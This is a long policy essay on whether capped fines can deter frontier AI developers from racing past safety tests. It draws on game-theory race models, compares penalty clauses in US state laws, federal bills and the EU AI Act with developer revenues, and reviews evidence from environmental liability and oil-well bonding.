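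*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a second paper by the same economists, models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances steadily. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome among strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. If the danger is high, only a slower pace is stable. At intermediate levels, both are stable. A slower pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. This could justify a heavy separate penalty for concealing a training run or filing a false report, even where nobody has released anything dangerous.

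There is some evidence that the leading companies see themselves in a coordination game. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These remarks did not commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would do.

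### More rivals, and rivals who are behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, which allows for more than two teams. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. The teams' "enmity", e, is 0 if they do not care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, so skill matters more than cutting corners when μ is high.

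If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider fines, but their equations can be used to calculate how the fine needed depends on the number of rivals. Suppose every team pays a fine in proportion to the safety it gives up, whether or not it wins. To restore full safety, the fine for taking no precautions would have to equal half the value of winning if there are two teams, and 80 percent of it if there are five. A start-up might be unable to pay that much.

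In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when two teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. *Racing to Ruin* appears to reach the opposite finding because the firms in that later model can see a rival stop and then stop too, while the teams here choose their safety level once and cannot react. A regulator may do better to publish whether each developer is following the rules than how close each one is to a breakthrough.

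The team that is behind may be the bigger problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race, where a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Applying its formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which small differences in capability matter a lot shows that two equal states can sustain a mutual pause if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is about 9 times as bad, each will pause even while the other races. The harm from catastrophe does not fully cancel out when a state compares pausing with racing, because a state that pauses may still win, and if it does there is no catastrophe.

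Now suppose one state would win 90 percent of the time if both kept the same pace, and catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leading state pauses, and the other races because it sees this as its only chance to overtake. Similarly, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players who were losing made more unsafe choices.

The developer most tempted to break the rules may also have the least money to lose, which makes it hard to draft an effective fine. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would be smallest for that developer.

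### Taking money or taking time

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) test sanctions in a model where teams copy whichever strategy has been most successful instead of calculating which is best. In each round, a team either takes precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. The first team to finish wins a large prize, but if it skipped precautions, it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its own gains.

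When unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster. Above 78 percent, safe behaviour spreads without any sanctions. Below 33 percent, the teams do better on average by taking the risk. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe behaviour spreads even though all the teams would be better off if everyone were safe.

In this model, a safe team sanctions an unsafe one by slowing it down rather than fining it, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. The safe team also loses some speed. In the middle zone, these sanctions reduce unsafe behaviour even when both teams lose the same amount of speed. If the sanction stops the unsafe team altogether, safe behaviour has the advantage throughout the zone.

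Han and colleagues also tested a version in which unsafe teams are sometimes caught and lose everything they earned in that round. Their results held, and they concluded that only speed matters in a short race. The final prize is 10,000, while the whole market is worth 4 in each round, so losing a round's income barely changes the calculation. A capped fine on a developer chasing an enormous prize could be just as ineffective. An order to withdraw the model until it passes the skipped test would take away the lead the developer broke the law to get.

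Sanctions did harm in the low-risk zone, where effective punishment suppressed risks that were worth taking. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) also warns that unconditional sanctions can lower welfare in a short race, and *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes voluntary commitments as a way to avoid this. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding safe teams while the risk is unknown, since rewards did not cause over-regulation. But in their model a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk. If it would also ruin everyone else, the risks worth taking would be far smaller than 33 percent, and the case for sanctions would be stronger.

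### A rival the law cannot reach

This assumes that the penalty applies to every racer. Suppose a country imposes a certain forfeiture of 200 on its own developer, while a foreign rival pays nothing. The domestic developer now waits until the system is worth 333, but the foreign one still deploys at 111. At any value in between, the foreign developer goes first and the chance of catastrophe is still 10 percent. If the foreign system had only a 0.8 probability of being safe, the law would have doubled the chance of catastrophe to 20 percent. Roussel and colleagues quote a version of this objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

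Extending the law to foreign companies has limited effect. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, notes that a foreign developer can be liable for harm it does in a country, but a court may struggle to collect if the company has few assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. He also expects strict liability rules to push some development abroad. He sees little prospect of liability influencing governments, since officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones. Fines would have little influence on a state laboratory for the same reason.

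The objection is strongest when the foreign rival is close behind. If a required test takes two months and the nearest developer not covered by the law is six months behind, a company can run the test and still come first. Tan acknowledges that a leader that can verify its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time can ignore the race and decide as a lone actor would, at 222 instead of 111. He adds that verification may backfire near the end of the race, when a developer that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

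Many of the closest rivals are also under the same law. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are all American, so a federal penalty would bind them all. Each could then obey without fearing that the others would use the delay to overtake it.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much it matters whether a rule binds everyone. He models three companies going through the most dangerous period of AI development, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He assumes that at full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, set to serve the companies' joint interest, it would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk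 falls by much less. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Still, one company's restraint reduces the risk somewhat in this model, whereas in the two-player example above it only lets the foreign rival go first.

Gan's results also suggest that a fine for skipping safety work could leave most of the danger in place if the companies kept racing, even if every company did the required work. In the model, a law forcing every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 75 percent to about 54 percent. In September 2026 the five companies and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It contains no penalties and no limit on speed, and in the model it does not slow the race.

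### Making second place worth more

Developers would also race less if they lost less by coming second. In the two-player model, raising the follower's share, S, has this effect directly. With I, D and π as before, Tan's formula implies that a share of one third is enough to raise the racer's threshold from 111 to the planner's 333 without any penalty. He suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement made in advance to share the extraordinary profits of AGI. The required share rises as the catastrophe gets worse but never exceeds one half.

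Armstrong and colleagues find the same pattern when they lower enmity. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero with two teams, and from 80 to 60 percent with five. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds profit-sharing to the Armstrong model. Gan considers a more drastic form of sharing, where every company publishes its research findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace of the common rule. He notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

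Sharing the prize could make a capped fine much more useful. If the follower's share, S, is above zero and forfeiture is certain, the racer's threshold is (I + K) divided by (1 − 2S)π, where K is the penalty. With a capped penalty of 50, the threshold reaches 333 when the follower's share is 25 percent. Without a penalty, the share would have to be 33 percent, and without sharing, the penalty would have to be 200.

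Under a sharing clause, a developer that expects a large share for coming second may leave its rival to pay for the investment, so that both hold back even when the system is safe enough to deploy. Tan prefers too much delay to too little, because society can recover from a postponed benefit. The clause also has to bind the winner after the race, when it may be powerful enough to refuse to share.

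Sharing the prize also wouldn't restrain a developer that thinks its rival is careless. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, this developer would still deploy a system of any value, even if it had to give the follower half the prize, to prevent its rival from causing a catastrophe. It would value a penalty that also stops the rival more than a share of the profits.

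## How fines in current laws and bills compare with what developers stand to gain

In the worked example, a $40 billion fine was enough to deter the developer from skipping a safety test, as long as the state imposed and collected it half the time. American state laws on frontier AI cap fines at $1 million to $3 million per violation. The European Union caps them at a share of revenue, which comes to billions of dollars for the largest companies. Some bills before Congress would impose daily fines. Comparing these amounts requires knowing what conduct each one applies to.

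### How to read a penalty clause

Five details determine how much a penalty clause can cost a developer: which companies it covers, what counts as one violation, whether each further day counts as another, what the maximum fine depends on, and whether someone must be harmed before the fine applies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, is a useful text for practising how to find these details. Its page on the bill tracker LegiScan, *US HB9925* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

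The bill sorts developers into three tiers. A "frontier developer" is any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A "large" frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It must also publish a safety framework, follow it, pay for an independent audit every year and register with the Commerce Department. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, and must also hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The totals include affiliates, so a company cannot drop to a lower tier by splitting its work between subsidiaries.

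The maximum fine for most breaches is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A developer that went a year without its required audit could owe $365 million. If it also ignored its safety framework all year, the total could be $730 million. Without the daily rule, a court might treat the same conduct as two violations and limit the fine to $2 million.

Daily fines partly make up for slow detection, since a breach that goes undetected for two years draws twice the fine of one that goes undetected for a year. They do less to deter a short breach with lasting effects. Suppose a developer releases a model and only then runs a month-long test that its framework required beforehand. The breach arguably ends after 30 days and the fine stops at $30 million, but the developer keeps its head start.

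These fines penalize conduct, so the government can collect them before anyone is harmed. A very large developer must hire a verifier to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It owes a fine if it refuses to hire one, withholds records or misrepresents its response to the verifier's recommendations. It does not owe a fine for safeguards the verifier finds inadequate unless it has also broken its own framework or the government's rules for frameworks.

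According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and disobeying the order would carry a heavier fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. A final order lapses after 90 days unless renewed, so one violation lasting the full term could cost up to $900 million. This fine gives the developer no reason to hold back before the Secretary issues an order.

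The fine for failing to register, or for registering with false information, is a flat $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. But the registration duty is in the same section as the $1 million clause, which covers any violation of "this section". A government lawyer could argue for the higher amount, and the developer could reply that the specific clause overrides the general one. Adding a sentence to the bill that says which clause applies would settle the question.

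All these amounts come from the July text. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan has since revised the bill and that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, is not formally on the new version. The fines may have changed too. Unlike the July text, which would have displaced state laws on the same subjects, the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, so a developer could face federal and state penalties for the same conduct.

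### Maximums in the laws already passed

California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company can break the law by failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a serious incident or not following its own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations.

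SB 53 does not say whether each day is a new violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act and suggests that the draft may be more lenient despite its daily fines. The draft clearly limits a continuing violation to $1 million a day, whereas a state might be able to prove several violations on one day. But a court could also treat a year-long failure as a single violation of state law. If a developer ran poor tests on three models for 100 days, the maximum fine under SB 53 might be $1 million, $3 million or $300 million, depending on how the court counts violations.

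The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to cut the amounts to $1 million and $3 million, and the amended law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which also allows up to $3 million for later violations. The governor of Illinois had not yet signed it when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its comparison, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it among three enacted state frontier laws.

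Higher maximum fines for repeat offenders do little to deter a developer planning one decisive release, because that developer may only ever commit a first violation. They make sense for paperwork, which a company files repeatedly.

Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it sets the amount according to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", so the Commission can fine them for weak safeguards as well as for missing documents. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* explains that companies can show compliance more easily by following a Code of Practice.

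A drafter who borrows the European formula should specify which company's turnover counts. A 3 percent fine could be many times larger if it is based on the turnover of the parent company rather than the subsidiary that trained the model.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Maximum civil penalty | Does each day count separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | $1 million per violation | Unclear |
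| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Unclear |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Replaced by the amended version | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | Unclear |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted | $3 million for later violations | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, but duration affects the amount |
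| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Bill, since revised | $1 million per violation; $10 million for breaching an emergency order; flat $10,000 for registration failures | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | None; the minimum is $1 million | Yes |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for later violations | No |

SB 1047 is the only one in the table whose main penalty required harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

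### The other bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the only bill in the table with a minimum fine and no maximum. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The minimum would not hurt the largest companies much, because a full year of violations would cost $365 million, less than a thousandth of Alphabet's annual revenue. Biometric Update, in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, expects the fine to hurt even these companies. A court could order more than the minimum, but that is the only figure in the bill, and judges might stay close to it.

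Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by the Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Because the offence would be releasing a model without approval, a fine would have to exceed everything the developer expected to earn from that release to deter it, not just the cost of the test it avoided.

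The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models inside AI companies. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) promised "civil penalties for violations" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* but did not name a sum. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, but only the fines could do much to prevent an unrecoverable catastrophe. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

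If Congress does not pass these bills before its current term ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### SB 1047 and the cost of computing

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have capped the fine for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model involved, based on average cloud computing prices at the time. The cap for later violations was 30 percent. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the lowest cap for a first violation was about $10 million. For a $1 billion training run, the caps would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones.

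Under this formula, the maximum fine would not be tiny even for a young company with little revenue, because such a company can still rent a great deal of computing power. The maximum would also rise with spending on the model, and a company that spends more probably expects to earn more. Regulators could estimate the maximum from the size of the training run and public prices, without agreeing with the developer on what the model was worth.

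But computing cost is a poor guide to the racing gain. If the model in the worked example cost $1 billion to train, the $40 billion fine would be 40 times the computing cost, whereas SB 1047 allowed at most 30% of that cost. As developers learn to train equally capable models more cheaply, a fine based on computing cost would also fall, while the gain from releasing the model and the danger stayed the same.

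The compute-based penalty also had a narrower trigger than the penalties in the later laws. It applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. The state could therefore act before a disaster, but only if it could prove that the threat was imminent. A developer that skipped a test on a model that turned out to be safe would probably have escaped this penalty. SB 53's maximum penalties for large models are much lower, but the state does not have to prove danger to impose them.

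### What the maximums mean to real companies

The simplest way to judge a maximum fine is by how long the company takes to bring in that much revenue. Amazon reported revenue of about $717 billion for 2025, and Alphabet reported about $403 billion. OpenAI said in March 2026 that its revenue was about $2 billion a month, and Anthropic said in February that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year.

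| Developer | $1 million | $3 million | $10 million | 3% of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44 seconds | 2 minutes | 7 minutes | 11 days ($21.5 billion) |
| Alphabet | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 13 minutes | 11 days ($12.1 billion) |
| OpenAI | 22 minutes | 1.1 hours | 3.7 hours | 11 days ($720 million) |
| Anthropic | 38 minutes | 1.9 hours | 6.3 hours | 11 days ($420 million) |

OpenAI and Anthropic were both growing fast when they gave these figures. If their revenue has grown since then, they would need less time to earn the amount of a fixed fine, but a fine of 3 percent of annual revenue always equals about 11 days of that year's revenue.

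Capital spending gives a sense of how much the companies will pay to compete in AI. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects, and Alphabet up to $205 billion. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest fine for one continuing violation, $10 million a day, would come to $3.65 billion over a full year, less than 2 percent of either budget.

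A fixed fine is a much larger share of revenue for a small developer. A company that only just qualified as "large" under the July bill would have averaged about $46,000 a day in revenue over the previous three years, so a fine of $1 million a day would be roughly 22 times its daily revenue. For the smallest "very large" developer, the same fine would be about a fifth of daily revenue.

A fine set as a percentage of revenue treats companies of different sizes more evenly, but it doesn't reflect most of what young companies are worth. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February, mainly for what they might earn later. The EU's maximum fine was about 0.1 percent of either company's value, and about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's, which was around $4 trillion in early 2026. Fines on companies like these would currently reach the statutory cap long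 before they exceeded what the company was worth, so the statutory cap is what limits deterrence.

### Which clauses could outweigh the gain

Suppose a developer the size of OpenAI in March 2026 could release a new model one month early by skipping a required test, and the model would raise its revenue by 10 percent. The extra month would bring in $200 million. For simplicity, this example counts all of that as profit and ignores the developer's own expected losses. If the state imposes and collects the fine half the time, the fine has to be at least $400 million to offset the gain.

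Under SB 53, a court could impose a $400 million fine only if it found 400 separate violations. The amended RAISE Act would require more than 130. Under the FRONTIER Act, the ordinary penalty for one violation would reach $30 million over a month. To reach $400 million, the attorney general would have to prove about 13 or 14 violations on each day of that month, or show that one violation had lasted 400 days.

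The clause that fines developers $10 million a day is a stronger deterrent. If the Commerce Secretary had already ordered the developer to suspend the model, ignoring the order for a month would cost $300 million. Because the government would be watching, the chance of having to pay might be 90 percent, which makes the expected penalty $270 million, more than the $200 million gain. But for Alphabet, a 10 percent rise in revenue for a month is worth about $3.4 billion, far more than the penalty.

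The EU's maximum fine would also be enough for the smaller developer. At 50 percent enforcement, the expected fine is $360 million, half of the $720 million maximum. Because the fine and the gain both rise with revenue, the European maximum could outweigh a head start of up to about 55 days on a model that adds 10 percent to revenue, whatever the company's size. This assumes that the Commission would impose the full 3 percent, which it might reserve for the worst cases.

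A lasting lead is worth far more than a month of extra sales. If coming first raised the same developer's revenue by 10 percent for five years, it would gain $12 billion. To offset that, a fine imposed half the time would have to be $24 billion, a full year's revenue. None of the American maximums comes near this without thousands of violations, and the EU's maximum for this developer is $720 million. Deterring the developer in the worked example would take a maximum fine of about 10 percent of revenue if it had Alphabet's revenue, and 167 percent if it had OpenAI's.

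New York cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Both amounts are small next to billions of dollars, so the cut made almost no difference to a developer competing for that much. It may have mattered more for the smaller breaches that these laws mostly cover.

### The defence of low maximums

Defenders of small fines can reply that this comparison uses the wrong offence, because the laws mainly require companies to publish and report information. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly calls the July FRONTIER Act "a visibility bill at heart", though one with severe penalties. If a report costs $300,000 to write and anyone can see that it is missing, a $1 million fine is more than enough to deter a company from skipping it.

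This works well for a missing report but badly for a false one. A developer might hide a test result because an honest report would force it to delay a release under its own framework. The lie saves it the cost of the delay, which was $200 million in the example above. False reports are also much harder to detect than missing ones. A law that relies on disclosure needs its highest fines for deception, yet SB 53 has the same $1 million maximum for a late document and for a false statement about catastrophic risk. The July FRONTIER Act also has one maximum for both, and it exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

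Another defence of capped fines is that the fine is only part of what an offender pays. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* describes the penalties in the American laws as small, but notes that damages for an incident would be separate and fall under existing liability law. Those damages could far exceed the fine, but only if someone survives to sue for them.

A damaged reputation and lost contracts could cost a developer more than the fine itself. If OpenAI were publicly found to have broken its safety promises and lost 1 percent of its revenue for a year as a result, it would lose about $240 million, or 240 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. A business customer might have a contract that lets it leave if its supplier breaks the law, and a government might choose another supplier. This pressure works only if the breach becomes public and customers have an alternative. It is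 weakest when the breach helped the developer build the best model, because customers who want that model may stay.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a campaign group, and other organisations told Senate leaders in a letter that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They accuse AI companies of not being fully open about incidents in which the companies lost control of unreleased models. If they are right, outsiders may not learn enough for concern about reputation to deter companies. The organisations ask for mandatory standards and independent audits, not larger fines, but the two are connected because companies would gain more by breaking a standard that required costly safeguards than by failing to publish a document.

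High fines might also make companies less candid. Under SB 53, a developer writes the safety framework that the state then holds it to. If departing from a promise could cost the company $40 billion, its lawyers would want it to promise as little as possible. The July FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a serious incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. A huge fine for whatever caused the incident would also give managers a reason not to look into it closely.

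Drafters can deal with much of this without keeping every maximum low. The July bill lets the government set minimum requirements for frameworks, which limits how vague the frameworks can be. A law could also set lower fines for breaches that companies report themselves. If managers think a concealed breach has a 50% chance of costing the company $40 billion, reporting it is cheaper on average as long as the fine for a reported breach is below $20 billion. A high maximum also doesn't oblige a court to fine a company billions for filing a form late. The July bill already sets different amounts for registration failures, ordinary breaches and disobeying an emergency order. A legislature could add a much higher amount for knowingly releasing a model without a required safety test.

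### No fines so far

As of early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission appears to have announced a fine under these rules. The closest thing to a test case came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

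Until a court decides such a case, developers can only guess how likely a fine is and how a judge would count violations. In the first judgment, how the court counts violations could matter more than the size of the fine. If it held that each day of a broken promise was a separate violation, the maximum fine under SB 53 for a year-long breach would rise from $1 million to $365 million.

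## What fines and limited assets have done in other industries

No regulator has yet fined a developer under the frontier AI laws, so evidence on how companies respond to capped penalties has to come from other industries. The evidence on the firm-value cap is fairly good, because courts and legislatures have sometimes changed how much a company with few assets stands to lose, and economists have measured the effects. There is less good evidence on fines that are too small for the company paying them.

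### Chemical plants whose parents no longer had to pay

Under the Superfund law of 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency can make the owner or operator of a toxic site pay to clean it up, even after the site has closed. A clean-up costs $43 million on average, which can be more than a subsidiary owns. Until 1998, federal courts disagreed about when the parent company had to pay the rest. Some held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Others held it liable only if there were grounds to disregard the legal separation between the two companies ("pierce the corporate veil"). In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, so parents in some regions gained a protection that parents elsewhere already had.

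*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. Plants with no parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, showed no increase.

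Output and employment at the plants barely changed, so the extra pollution did not come from higher production. But the plants made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. As Shavell's model predicts, companies that expected to pay for less of the harm spent less on preventing it. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries with below-average credit scores, whose parents were the most likely to benefit from the ruling. It also came mainly from companies whose executives' pay rose when the share price became more volatile. Akey and Appel warn that the plants in these smaller comparisons also differed in other ways.

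For AI, the closest parallel is a technology group that trains its models in a subsidiary with little money. A drafter can guard against this by letting the state collect a penalty from the whole group. The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI. The subsidiaries were still liable themselves, and separate federal rules on waste disposal still applied to working plants, so the ruling removed only part of their incentive to take precautions. A developer without such rules might cut its precautions by much more. On the other hand, an AI catastrophe might kill the people who decided to risk it, whereas a parent company's managers could live far from a leaking landfill.

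### Texas oil producers who had to post a bond

Texas made it harder for oil and gas companies to avoid cleanup costs. Operators are supposed to plug exhausted wells with cement, because an open well can pollute groundwater. Four-fifths of operators earned about $1 million a year or less, and a small firm could avoid the cost of plugging by going out of business and leaving the state with an "orphan well". In 2001, the legislature required every operator to have a bond that the state could claim if the operator left pollution behind.

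Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects of the bond requirement. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months long before, so whether a firm needed its bond early or late in that period was close to random.

The bonds were small. Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), which contains an earlier version of the study, lists the required coverage as $2 per foot of well depth, or a flat $25,000 for up to ten wells and $250,000 for the largest operators. Nearly all firms bought their bonds from insurers, usually for 1 to 2.5 percent of the bond's value a year. Firms that looked risky could pay 10 to 15 percent or more, and might also have to put up collateral. For a $25,000 bond, a safe firm would usually pay at most $625 a year,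 while a risky one could pay $2,500 or more.

The effects, taken from Boomhower's online appendix, were large for such modest sums:

| Outcome | Change after the bond requirement |
|---|---|
| Share of firms leaving the industry that year | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of firms | Down about 5% |
| Orphan wells per lease left by departing firms | Down 65% |
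| Violations of water protection rules | Down about 24% |
| Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well's pressure | Down 69%, or 51% when measured against Louisiana |

The figures for departures and output are the most reliable, because the staggered deadlines let Boomhower separate the effect of the bond from other events. The figures for pollution and blowouts rest mainly on comparing the years before and after, so something else could have contributed. Boomhower checked every other rule the state's oil regulator introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found only minor ones.

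Part of the improvement came from bad operators leaving. In the 2015 version, the firms that left had 42 percent more violations per well than those that stayed, and about 88 percent of their leases passed to other operators. But the firms that stayed also became more careful, and they accounted for most of the fall in violations. The largest fifth of firms changed little. They already had enough to lose before the law, and few had been abandoning wells.

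The bonds worked even though a bad blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars, far more than the bonds covered. The bond rate of $2 per foot was also the regulator's estimate of the cost of plugging a well. An operator that abandoned one well of average depth (3,300 feet) without plugging it saved about $6,600, and the state could claim about the same amount from its bond. The penalty therefore roughly matched the gain, as the deterrence condition requires. The match was looser for firms with flat-rate bonds, since plugging ten such wells would cost $66,000 and the bond was only $25,000.

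Fixed sums also fall behind costs. According to the Pulitzer Center (2021), bonds covered a sixth of what Texas spent on cleaning up abandoned wells in 2015. When Boomhower wrote his thesis, the minimum bond on federal land had not risen since 1960. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) reports that the minimum is now $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state. It puts the average cost of plugging a well and restoring the land at $71,000, so the minimum pays for seven wells. A legislature that writes a dollar figure into an AI law should expect the same problem, probably within a few years instead of decades.

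For everyday harms, the largest AI developers resemble the big oil companies that the bond hardly affected, but for a catastrophe they are closer to the small oil firms in the study. The developer in the worked example was worth $500 billion and risked $10 trillion of harm, 20 times its value. A family oil firm worth $1 million that risks a $20 million blowout is in the same position.

Insurers would be less help with AI, though, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and none has a record of catastrophes to study. Insurers could tell safe oil producers from risky ones because thousands of firms had records of violations and unpaid bills.

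### Dangerous work that moves to smaller companies

Companies can also respond to liability by moving dangerous work to other firms. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, examined harms that take many years to appear, such as diseases caused by chemicals at work. The delay gives a company time to move the hazardous task into a separate small firm, which will have few assets when the claims arrive. They linked tougher liability rules in the early 1970s to more small corporations entering risky industries. If they are right, higher penalties shift some of the danger to companies that cannot pay them.

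Boomhower objects that their study compares whole industries, which differ in many ways besides their exposure to lawsuits. Later work supports only part of their account. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) compared US states with and without strict liability, which makes polluters pay for clean-ups even when they have not been careless. Strict liability made toxic releases rarer and less severe, though not among the smallest firms, according to Boomhower's summary. Alberini and Austin concluded that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

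The best recent evidence again comes from oil wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) follows hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8 percent of wells change hands in a typical year. Wells with little income left to earn are more likely to be sold, often to a smaller company. NBER's summary of the study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than unsold ones. The gap was about 13 points between wells sold by one small firm to another and wells that a large firm had kept.

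Some of these sales make economic sense, because a small firm with low running costs can keep an old well producing for longer. The study does not show how many sellers were mainly trying to escape the cost of plugging. But Texas required bonds for most of the period, so bonding has not removed the opportunity to escape that cost by selling. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's account of the research (2026), the financial guarantees states demand are often too low to get wells plugged.

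A developer could not easily hand a billion-dollar training run to a company with no money, but it could license the finished model to such a company. That company might then release the model in a form that the developer's safety framework would not allow. The FRONTIER Act's rule on affiliates would not prevent this, because an independent customer or contractor is not an affiliate. A drafter could close that gap by making the developer responsible for tests on the model no matter who releases it.

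### What fines have achieved

Texas could already fine companies before the bonds, but the firm-value cap limited what it could collect. In 2001 and 2002, the state imposed about $5.2 million in penalties for breaking oil and gas rules and collected about $1.7 million, roughly a third, according to figures that Boomhower cites. The most common reason for non-payment was that the company had gone out of business and had no assets, so doubling the fines would have done little to raise the share collected.

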